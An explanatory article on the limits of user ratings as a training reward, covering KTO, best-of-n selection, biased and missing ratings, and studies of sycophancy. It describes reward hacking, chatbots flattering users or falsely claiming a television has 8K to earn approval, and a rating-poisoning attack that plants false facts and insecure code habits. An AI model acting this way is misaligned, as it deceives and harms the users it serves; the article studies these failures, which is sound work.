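# The limits of user ratings as a reward for training language models

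## How a thumbs-up becomes a change in the model

User ratings are marks, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, that people attach to a chatbot's responses. The companies that run chatbots log these ratings, and some use them in training so that the next version of the model gives more responses like the ones users liked and fewer like the ones they disliked. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a reward based on user ratings to the training of an update it released in April 2025. Meta has described two systems that use ratings this way, one for the Meta AI assistant and one for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Because a rating applies to a whole response, and most responses never get one, training on ratings can strengthen features that nobody meant to reward, such as flattery, a cheerful farewell or a verbal tic.

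### Probabilities and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far, including the user's message, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds more than 50,000. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore has a range of possible answers to a question, some likely and some rare, and training changes the model by moving probability from some answers to others.

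Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has the model write responses to a prompt, scores each one, and updates the model to give high-scoring responses more often and low-scoring ones less often. At OpenAI, this score, called the reward, combines several signals with different weights, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treat each choice of a token as a separate action, but a rating supplies only one number for the whole response, and the usual training step applies that number equally to every token.

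### Ratings and paid annotation

The established source of human judgement is paid annotation. In the usual arrangement, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The developer and the firm that supplies the annotators agree beforehand on long written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. Even a small contract takes about six weeks and costs around $500,000.

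Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can then score any response. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score r and takes the probability that people prefer response A to response B to be

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher has about an 88% chance. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the topic, the difficulty of the question and the mood of the conversation cancel out.

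Users see one response, rather than two to compare, and choose whether to click without instructions on what a thumbs-up should mean. One user may click because the answer was right and another because it was kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that the standard method for comparisons does not directly apply to such data.

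Companies still want the data, for good reasons. Williams and colleagues note that the feedback is free, that pleasing users is in the company's commercial interest, and that individual feedback could help a model suit each person. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) add that yes-or-no labels are more abundant than comparisons and quicker to collect, which also makes it easier to hear from groups that are usually left out. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

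*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators apply preferences defined by researchers, while the people who actually use a chatbot have goals and values that the guidelines may miss. It also gives some evidence that users' ratings are more than noise. Among new users of Meta AI, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day responses that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for the number of prompts each person sent on the first day, among other things. These are still correlations, and users may return to a product without having received good help from it.

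### Three routes from ratings to training

One way to use the marks is to train a second model to predict them. This user-signal model reads a conversation and a response, and puts out the probability q that a user will give the response, say, a heart. Its training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)],

where s is 1 if the user gave the heart and 0 if not. If a heart did come, the loss is about 0.1 when the model had predicted a 90% chance and 4.6 when it had predicted 1%, so confident mistakes cost the most. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, and the team raised the share to 10% in the training data so that the model would see enough of them. The predicted probabilities then come out too high across the board. That does little harm, because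 the model's job is to tell which of several responses is likelier to earn a heart.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the account of Meta's AI characters, describes training separate models for several signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. Such a model can score responses that no user has seen, so its output can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which produces millions of them.

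Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does without the second model and trains the chatbot directly on responses that carry a label of good or bad. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. For each labelled response, KTO computes how far training has raised its probability above that in the starting model (the model as it was before this round):

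g = log [probability now / probability under the starting model].

It then compares g with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model's outputs have moved in general. Training raises the total of the values contributed by each response, which are σ(κ(g − z)) for a good response and σ(κ(z − g)) for a bad one. The constant κ sets how soon the value levels off.

The reference point matters most. If the model makes a good response more likely through a crude shift that changes everything it writes, z rises along with g and nothing is gained. To make progress, the model has to learn what is particular to the good responses. Because of the levelling-off, an example whose g is very far from z has almost no influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this partly useful, because such an example may be mislabelled, but they acknowledge that the method may also ignore hard examples it should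 learn from. Where good labels are scarce, developers can give them more weight. With ten bad examples for every good one, the researchers recommend counting each good one ten to fifteen times as heavily.

In experiments on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of responses. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which left no pairs and removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers won 63% of comparisons against a fixed set of reference answers, and the DPO model's won 60%, a difference within the margin of error. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for such results: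 training a classifier on good and bad labels also implicitly reduces the DPO loss.

These results show that labels need not come in pairs. They are much weaker evidence about users' clicks, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their labels by splitting existing comparisons into one response labeled good and one labeled bad. Williams and colleagues tested a setup closer to a live product, though with simulated users. They collected conversations with the current model, used KTO to train it on those with the best and worst feedback, and repeated the process with the updated model.

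The remaining route is best-of-n selection. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model or a user-signal model, and keeps the highest-scoring one as a training example. Han and colleagues used this method with n = 4 for their heart-predicting model. Nie and colleagues took prompts from real user traffic, added the best response to the training set only if its score passed a threshold, and rebuilt the set for each new version of the model. They based their main score on annotators' comparisons and used predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation only to help with the ranking, because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

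Selecting the best of n responses has quite a strong effect even when n is small. The chance that the best one falls in the top tenth of what the model would ordinarily write is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one response, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen.

### The objective and its ideal solution

A model trained to maximise a learned reward and nothing else may drift into text that scores well and reads badly, or makes no sense at all. Developers therefore charge for the distance it travels. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model p gives every response the same probability as the starting model p₀ and grows as the two move apart:

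KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)], summed over all responses y to a prompt.

Training then looks for the p that maximises

expected reward − KL(p ‖ p₀) / β.

The number β is the optimisation strength, and the objective divides the KL term by it. When β is small, the penalty for departing from the starting model is large, so the model barely changes. A large β shrinks that penalty, and training then increases the reward almost regardless of how far the model moves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form of the objective. Many other researchers, including Ethayarajh and colleagues, multiply the KL term by β, so a large β in their papers means weak optimisation.

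The problem has an exact solution. Take each response's probability under the starting model, multiply it by exp(β × reward), and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this solution, p′, is the only one that maximizes the objective. For any candidate p, the objective equals (log Z)/β − KL(p ‖ p′)/β. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero when p equals p′ and negative otherwise.

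Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 1 point higher. The higher-reward response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if β = 1, and 148 times as likely if β = 5.

Real training only approximates this formula, because it adjusts shared parameters and cannot set the probability of each response separately. The formula is still a good guide to what training is meant to achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies it without any training, by sampling 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting them. Best-of-n selection gives similar results. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, the results of best-of-n come close to the exponential solution, with n in the role of β.

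Because the ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities, a response that model would never give stays at probability zero, and the solution can only make other responses more or less likely. If the reward is a weighted sum in which ratings have weight w, the ratings term acts with strength β × w, so a developer can strengthen it by raising either number. Running k rounds with the same reward, each starting from the last round's model, gives the same result as a single round of strength k × β.

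### When the reward is a proxy

A proxy reward stands in for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly. Training on a user-signal model uses two proxies, because the click stands in for the quality of the response and the model's prediction stands in for the click. Training with KTO on raw ratings uses only the first proxy.

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward and what its designers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank responses in the same order as the true objective would. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of a program in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never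 finishes the race. Over-optimisation is increasing a proxy reward so far that the thing it stands for gets worse.

A toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can show all of these. A model can give three responses, A, B and C, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so the responses score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The starting model gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2%. Putting these numbers into the exponential formula gives the following.

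| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 90% | under 1% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The reward for C is too high from the beginning, but moderate optimisation still improves quality because most of the probability moves from B to A. Past some point, C gets most of the probability, and quality falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising.

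This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure". A developer who tested this reward on the starting model's ordinary output would have found little wrong with it, because 98 in 100 responses are either A or B, and the reward correctly ranks A above B.

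## Who rates, who stays silent and who rates to steer the model

Users of a real chatbot leave most responses unrated, whereas every response in the toy example had a score. A developer who wants to train on ratings therefore first has to decide how to interpret a missing rating.

### Counting silence as a "no"

The chance that a response gets a recorded thumbs-up is a product:

P(thumbs-up) = P(user rates) × P(thumbs-up, given that the user rates).

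The rating rate is the share of responses that users rate, and the approval among raters is the share of those ratings that are positive. A type of response can collect many thumbs-up because people like it or because it tends to arrive when people are likely to click. Someone who counts only thumbs-up sees the product of the two numbers and can't separate these explanations.

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a vague request with a clarifying question or a final answer. Users rarely rate the question because they are busy replying to it.

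| | Responses | Rating rate | Ratings | Approval among raters | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Final answers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 60% | 30 |

If silence counts as "no", final answers look 7.5 times better than clarifying questions, although raters approve of them less. A user-signal model whose label is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for everything else learns the chance that a user rates multiplied by the chance that a rater approves. If its predictions were the reward, training would favour a chatbot that guesses what the user meant over one that asks.

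One fix is to use only the responses that users rated, as KTO does when it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Clarifying questions then score 80% against 60%. But the 80% comes from only five ratings, four of them thumbs-up. If one of those four had been a thumbs-down, clarifying questions would have scored 60% too. A company with millions of conversations can collect enough ratings to fix that, but more ratings don't help if the people who rate differ from the people who don't.

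Suppose that final answers actually please 90% of users, but unhappy users are six times as likely to rate. Of 1,000 final answers, 900 please the user, and 3.3% of those users rate, which gives 30 thumbs-up. The other 100 disappoint, and 20% of those users rate, which gives 20 thumbs-down. These are the same counts as in the table. If happy and unhappy users are equally likely to rate a clarifying question, its true approval is 80%. Final answers are then the better response, and the repair has ranked the two in the wrong order.

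The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds of approval among raters = true odds × (rating rate of happy users / rating rate of unhappy users).

Here the true odds of approval are 9 to 1, and dividing by six gives 1.5 to 1, or 60% approval among those who rated. Without any assumption about the silent users, the log shows only that 30 people in 1,000 were happy and 20 were not, so true approval could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

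Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Recommender systems for films and music have the same problem, since people mostly rate what they chose to watch or hear, and they choose what they expect to like. A standard correction divides each count by the chance that such a user rates. In the example, 30 / 0.033 recovers the 900 happy users and 20 / 0.2 the 100 unhappy ones. But a company doesn't know these chances, because it doesn't know how many of the silent users were happy. It could ask a random sample of users for ratings and compare them with the volunteered ones, but some people will ignore the request, and they may also differ from those who respond.

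Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that a biased person's choices can be indistinguishable from an unbiased person's. In their model, a person repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, and misperceives some of the outcomes. The person sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). This person behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose options really have those success rates, so even unlimited observation of their choices can't tell the two apart. Deliberately making an option fail can expose a bias that grows with the person's confidence, but the same test can miss a fixed bias. The theorem covers choices rather than ratings, so it applies only by analogy, but the rating example has the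 same structure because two different populations of users leave identical logs.

### How often people rate

Few companies have published how often users rate responses. One of the clearest figures comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied the logs of an internal Google coding assistant over nine weeks from March to May 2025. The sample was 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. They had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. That is roughly one rating for every two developers, who sent an average of about 97 messages each. Hearts on Meta AI are rarer still, at about 0.1% of messages.

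Nam and colleagues also used a language model to judge the mood of each message that followed a response. About 7% of the developers' messages were negative and 1% positive. The automatic labels were right for 75% of a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, and were more reliable for complaints than for praise. The researchers suggest that complaints are more common because users have to say what was wrong to get a better answer, but don't need to say anything when the answer is already good.

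Praise is just as scarce in conversations with chatbots for the general public. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, since people often leave once they are satisfied. Silence is therefore a particularly poor sign of disapproval. The balance of praise and criticism may be different for thumbs ratings, because a thumbs-up takes one click rather than a written message. There is some evidence that the two kinds of feedback agree. In the 32 turns in the Google logs that had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative follow-up, the two matched more often than chance would explain.

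### Who the raters are

Logs record how often people rate, but little about who rates or why others don't. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though the association was weak. Among the 78 people who had not used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them (35%). People can therefore stay silent for reasons unrelated to the response, and a company that makes its rating buttons more visible may change who rates without changing the model.

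The survey's respondents don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. The researchers recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, where they screened people with a question about giving feedback. Over three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with ratings on 0.6% of turns, even given that one visit can include many messages. Most likely, the survey reached unusually keen raters and respondents overestimated how often they clicked. Keen raters still matter most for training because they contribute more of the ratings.

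The mix of raters can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. A growing share of these conversations could leave the user with false beliefs, or had the user hand value judgements or personal decisions over to the chatbot. That share rose sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but the researchers don't attribute it to them, partly because different people may have started rating. They also warn that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones.

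Among rated conversations, the worrying ones had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Comparing only rated conversations is right if not rating doesn't signal disapproval. But it leaves out users who had similar conversations and didn't rate them, and they may have liked them more or less than the raters did.

### Noise in the ratings that do arrive

Some clicks are careless or accidental. Purely random clicks shrink the differences between responses' approval rates but don't change which response rates higher. If 30% of clicks were coin flips, a true approval rate of 80% would appear as 71%, and a rate of 60% would appear as 57%. With enough data, a developer could still tell which is higher.

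People who take rating seriously also disagree. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list common problems with recruited labellers, including fatigue, distraction, misread instructions and picking the same option every time. They cite a project in which researchers and freelance labellers agreed on only 38% of cases in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. On a small subset, the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. A developer who pays for annotation can measure this disagreement by giving several people the same item, but usually only one user sees a given chatbot response, so there is no second rating to compare.

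Disagreement does more damage when it follows a pattern. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is useful for that person, but a model that learned from it would start giving everyone vegan recipes. The researchers had a language model sort complaints from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its judgments in a sample. The reason was usually visible because these complaints were written, but a thumbs-down from the person who wanted a vegan recipe would look the same as a thumbs-down for a wrong cooking time.

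Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied written feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read through these requests, they found that some users praised the model for not refusing an improper request, while others used praise to encourage it while trying to get harmful material from it. A training method that treats all praise alike would reward the model's responses in both cases.

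Liu and colleagues then ran such training, using KTO to make two 7-billion-parameter models favour responses that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. Mistral improved on most tests. Vicuna barely changed on a set of short questions and got worse on harder ones, where its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and 24.3 with the other. The users' feedback may not fully explain the poor results, because a language model had extracted it inaccurately. In conversations that the researchers had labelled message by message, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback.

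Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the idea that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise faulty responses with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem the user had raised 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, a strong AI judge chose it as the better revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If AI judges miss such fixes, earlier studies that relied on AI judges may have underrated user feedback.

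The evidence from real conversations is shaky, because an AI also decided whether a complaint had been fixed, and it agreed with human annotators only a little better than chance. Agreement was high in a parallel experiment where the researchers planted the errors themselves. The comments helped there too, raising the success rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller. So users often know something the model doesn't, but much of that knowledge is in the words of their comments, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record.

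### Rating to steer the model

The raters discussed so far have been sincere, but some people rate to cause mischief, and others rate to make the next model say a particular thing. Their influence is easy to underestimate because they can vote only on what the model itself writes, and thousands of ordinary users vote as well. Developers have also tended to think that training on preferences changes a model's tone more than its knowledge.

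Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested these assumptions on small open models. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the responses, but had no other access to training. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, and a standard preference dataset stood in for ordinary users' ratings. After training with KTO, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have detected the attack.

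The effect on facts was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it went back to what it had known before, even when the attacker had supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Bad coding habits were easier to strengthen, and the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. The attack was much weaker with DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers.

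The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, trained directly on the attacker's examples. A company may train on a small sample of its ratings, or use them only to build a user-signal model, which the experiments didn't cover. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

Their results do count against relying on honest users to outvote the attacker. The false financial claim still won 73% of the time when ordinary examples outnumbered the attacker's by a hundred to one, probably because ordinary ratings are about other subjects and so don't counteract the attacker's. Low rating rates also make honest users easier to outvote. If users rate 0.6% of responses, 1,000 answers on an obscure subject receive about six sincere ratings, which a small group can easily outnumber.

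A developer can limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data. This stops a lone enthusiast from skewing the data, but not someone with many accounts. Checking the factual claims in highly rated responses before training on them would catch invented animals and false headlines, but it is expensive and doesn't help with matters of taste or political slant.

A developer could also judge raters instead of single ratings and ignore accounts that keep disagreeing with everyone else, on the theory that a troll will give perverse ratings repeatedly. But a pharmacist who marks down a popular but wrong answer about drug doses also disagrees with everyone else, and a patient attacker can rate honestly most of the time. The method also needs a rating history for each account, and most people don't leave one. At the Google developers' rate, an average user would take nearly eight months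 to give two ratings.

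## What a rating measures

Even if every user rated every response sincerely, a rating could reflect only what the user knew when giving it. Users can usually tell whether a response is friendly, agrees with them, looks complete and arrived quickly. They often can't tell whether it is true, what it leaves out or what will happen if they follow it. If the chatbot has also acted for them, by editing files or sending messages, they may see only its report of what it did.

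### What users can check

How well a user can check an answer depends on the request. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see within a minute whether it works. Someone who asks which television has a certain feature finds out when the television arrives. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never find out, because a wrong answer doesn't always lead to harm, and when it does, the user may not connect the harm with the answer.

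When users can't check, their rating depends on a prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare the benefit that a user expects after reading a response with the benefit that the facts support. Let s stand for a possible state of the world, U(s) for what the user gains in that state, b(s) for the probability the user gives it after reading the response, and P(s) for a probability that the response can't influence. Then

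value when rating = Σ b(s) U(s)

value in hindsight = Σ P(s) U(s).

A chatbot can raise the value when rating just by making the user more optimistic, which changes b(s) and nothing else.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and gains 1 by buying one that has it but loses 1 by buying one that doesn't. No television in the shop has 8K, but the chatbot says that one does, and the shopper is 95% sure that this is true. Buying it then seems worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but is actually worth −1. An honest answer would lead to no purchase, which is worth 0. The false answer therefore looks better than the honest one until the television arrives.

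### Agreement and approval

Agreement is easy to notice, and people tend to like it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons by paid workers to find which features of a response people favour. They had a language model compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped.

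The same researchers tested whether people prefer the truth to a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two replies to a user who believed each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and to make it as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, which the researchers expected to make their judgements more reliable. A user who holds the belief may well be easier to please with agreement.

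The qualities people like in agreeable answers may be harmless. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three human preference datasets. It found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

In the Meta paper *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. An AI grader classified the users' claims and scored how far each response agreed with them. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of all response pairs in which people preferred the response that agreed more, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less. In the remaining pairs,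 the two responses agreed equally.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had asked | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally want flattery. But Chatbot Arena voters, who are probably the closest of these groups to ordinary users with a thumbs-up button, favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes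 were low to 16.3 when they were high.

### Advice about a quarrel

Personal advice is especially hard to judge because there is often no fact to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how people rate advice that takes their side and how it affects them.

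In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o had supported that person. Participants read either a supportive reply or one that agreed with the forum users. In the other experiment, 800 participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

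Participants in all three experiments rated the supportive advice 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the supportive adviser more and were more willing to return to it. Everyone gave a rating, so these differences can't come from who chose to rate.

The supportive advice also made people more convinced that they had been right. Compared with participants who got critical advice, they rated themselves 25% more in the right after the live chats, and 43% and 62% more after the imagined quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 10% after the live chats, and by 21% and 28% after the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had read supportive advice apologised or admitted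 fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read critical advice.

In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect users' dislike of being condemned. The experiments had no neutral adviser, though the researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as support.

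It is also unclear how often the supportive chatbot was wrong in the live chats, because nobody established who was to blame for those quarrels. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that people approve of bad advice, at least if one accepts the forum's verdict. In all three experiments, the researchers measured people's views and intentions right after the advice, so the results don't show whether any real relationship suffered.

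### Ratings before and after the outcome

A more direct test of immediate approval is to ask the same people again once they know how the advice turned out. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had to find a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shop hid the products' features, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, asked all participants for a second rating, and let buyers return their purchases.

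Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on judgements made right after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on judgements made after a simulated outcome. The score for true benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

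| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same ratings before the outcome, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings had a detectable correlation with true benefit only among users of the other chatbot. So how informative an immediate rating is depends on the chatbot as well as the rater, and ratings may be least informative about a model that misleads people.

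In this experiment, the outcome was clear and the researchers could reveal it within minutes. A larger language model played the customers during training, so the experiment doesn't show what training on real people's ratings would do. It is still good evidence about raters, because people gave all the ratings in the table.

The 2026 analysis by Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in rated conversations with Claude. Users rated potentially harmful conversations better than average. But the share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations where harm seemed to have happened because users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

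Users who had come to believe something false still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Some believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or confronting people. Most kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. Users therefore seem to give low ratings for harm they have noticed, and it is hard for people to notice that their own beliefs are false.

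Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the researchers often used regret as one of the signs that an action was harmful. They could also see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. The researchers treated each rating as applying to a whole conversation, and they couldn't tell how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Serious cases are also rare, and Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations has a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

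### The reasons people give

A company can ask people why they approve of a response, but their explanations may not be the real reasons. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people don't notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped in the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Fifty paid participants each read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one in each pair and explained their choice on the next page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. About 40% of participants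 showed some awareness of the swaps, for example by describing them in a questionnaire afterwards, but even these participants had missed most of the swaps at the time.

One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that response for its "specific and accurate information".

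Participants may still have had reasons for their original choices. Some gave explanations that fitted the response they had really chosen, even though they reported nothing wrong. Participants also couldn't see the two responses side by side when they explained their choices, and they had no personal stake in the questions. A user who has just tried a recipe or run some code has more evidence to base a rating on. But the participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their preferences were probably weak. The main lesson for user ratings is that praise for accuracy doesn't show that the user checked the facts. A complaint that names an error is more useful because a developer can look for the error.

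### The case for users' judgement

Users are often the best judges of whether a response met their needs, because they know what they were trying to do, whether they understood the explanation and whether a suggestion fits their budget or diet. A thumbs-down also usually points to a real problem, as OpenAI argues, because a user has to notice something wrong, such as a program that crashed or an instruction the chatbot ignored, before objecting. The main exception is an answer that is right but unwelcome, such as the news that the user was to blame for a quarrel.

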